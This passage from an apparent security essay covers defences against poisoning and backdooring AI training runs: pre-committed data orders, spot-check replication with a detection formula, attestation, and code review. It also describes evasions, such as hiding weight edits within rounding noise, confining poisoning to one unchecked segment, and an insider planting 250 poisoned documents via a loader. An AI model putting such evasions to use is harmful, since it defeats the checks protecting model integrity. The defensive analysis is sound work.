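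A developer can stop an attacker from choosing a harmful data order by committing to the order in advance. Before the run, the developer hashes the training program, settings and dataset, and deposits the hashes with someone else. The seed then comes from a public source of random numbers that publishes its next value only after the deposit. The program and the seed together determine the order. An attacker can't try thousands of seeds and pick a harmful one, because the seed isn't known until after the deposit. But if the job draws a new seed after every crash, someone who can crash it gets another try, so the program should derive later seeds from the original one.

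Recording what a training job was supposed to do adds almost no overhead, but it doesn't show whether the job did it. A second team can check by loading a checkpoint, repeating the training up to the next checkpoint on other machines, and comparing the weights. This can expose an intruder with root access to the original nodes, or a dishonest provider, as long as the second team gets its code and data from a separate source.

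Repeating everything would double the cost, so the second team would check a random sample. If a run has N segments, the attacker tampers with m of them and the team repeats k, the chance of catching at least one is:

```
1 − C(N − m, k) / C(N, k)
```

Here C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k segments out of N. A month of training with a checkpoint every 2.2 hours has about 330 segments, and repeating 33 of them adds 10% to the computing bill. The team then has an 89% chance of noticing if the attacker tampers with 20 segments, but only a 10% chance if the attacker tampers with one. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor with about four poisoned batches, which would easily fit into one segment. Random repetition is therefore a poor defence against the brief tampering that poisoning requires, and hashing every record is much cheaper.

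The comparison also has to allow for rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the result, and GPUs may add numbers in a different order each time. With three digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each 0.4 is lost in rounding, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101.

Ma and colleagues made runs repeat exactly only on single machines. When runs don't repeat exactly, the second team has to accept small differences between them, and a careful attacker could hide a change among those differences. An edit to seven neurons barely changes the average difference across billions of weights, but it would stand out more if the team compared neurons one by one.

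Cryptographic proofs can verify a calculation without repeating it, but they are currently far too slow. Chantasantitam and colleagues cite a system that takes about 15 minutes to verify one training step of an image classifier.

### Harmful code from someone with permission

Suppose Omar, who owns `loader.py` on the example cluster, adds a few lines that insert 250 poisoned documents into the data as it loads. The main job is allowed to run this file, so a virtual machine would run it like any other program. If Omar signed the file, the signature would be genuine. An attestation that covered the file would correctly report its hash. A second team that repeated the run with the same code would get the same poisoned model, and the matching weights would seem to confirm that nothing was wrong.

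These methods can establish which code and data produced a model, but someone still has to judge whether the code is harmful. *Protecting Confidentiality, Privacy and Integrity in Collaborative Learning* (2024) notes that several systems for protected training can't keep data private if the training code is malicious, so they require that the data's owners be able to inspect the code. The paper proposes running the code in a sandbox instead. A sandbox can limit what the code leaks, but the code can still poison the weights because training has to change them.

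A second person can make that judgement by reviewing the code, and attestation can then enforce it. The dataset could stay encrypted, with a separate service releasing the key only to a machine whose software matches the reviewed version. If Omar changed `loader.py` after the review, the job would get no data. Standard attestation leaves out packages that the job loads from `/shared/env` after the virtual machine starts, so it would have to be extended to cover them.

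Reviewers also have to see the code that runs. In 2024 a maintainer of xz, a compression program found on most Linux systems, used trust built over about two years to add a back door. Most of it was in test files that looked like damaged archives. The instruction that activated it was in the release packages but not in the public source code that a reviewer would normally read. A Microsoft engineer discovered it because logins had become about half a second slower.
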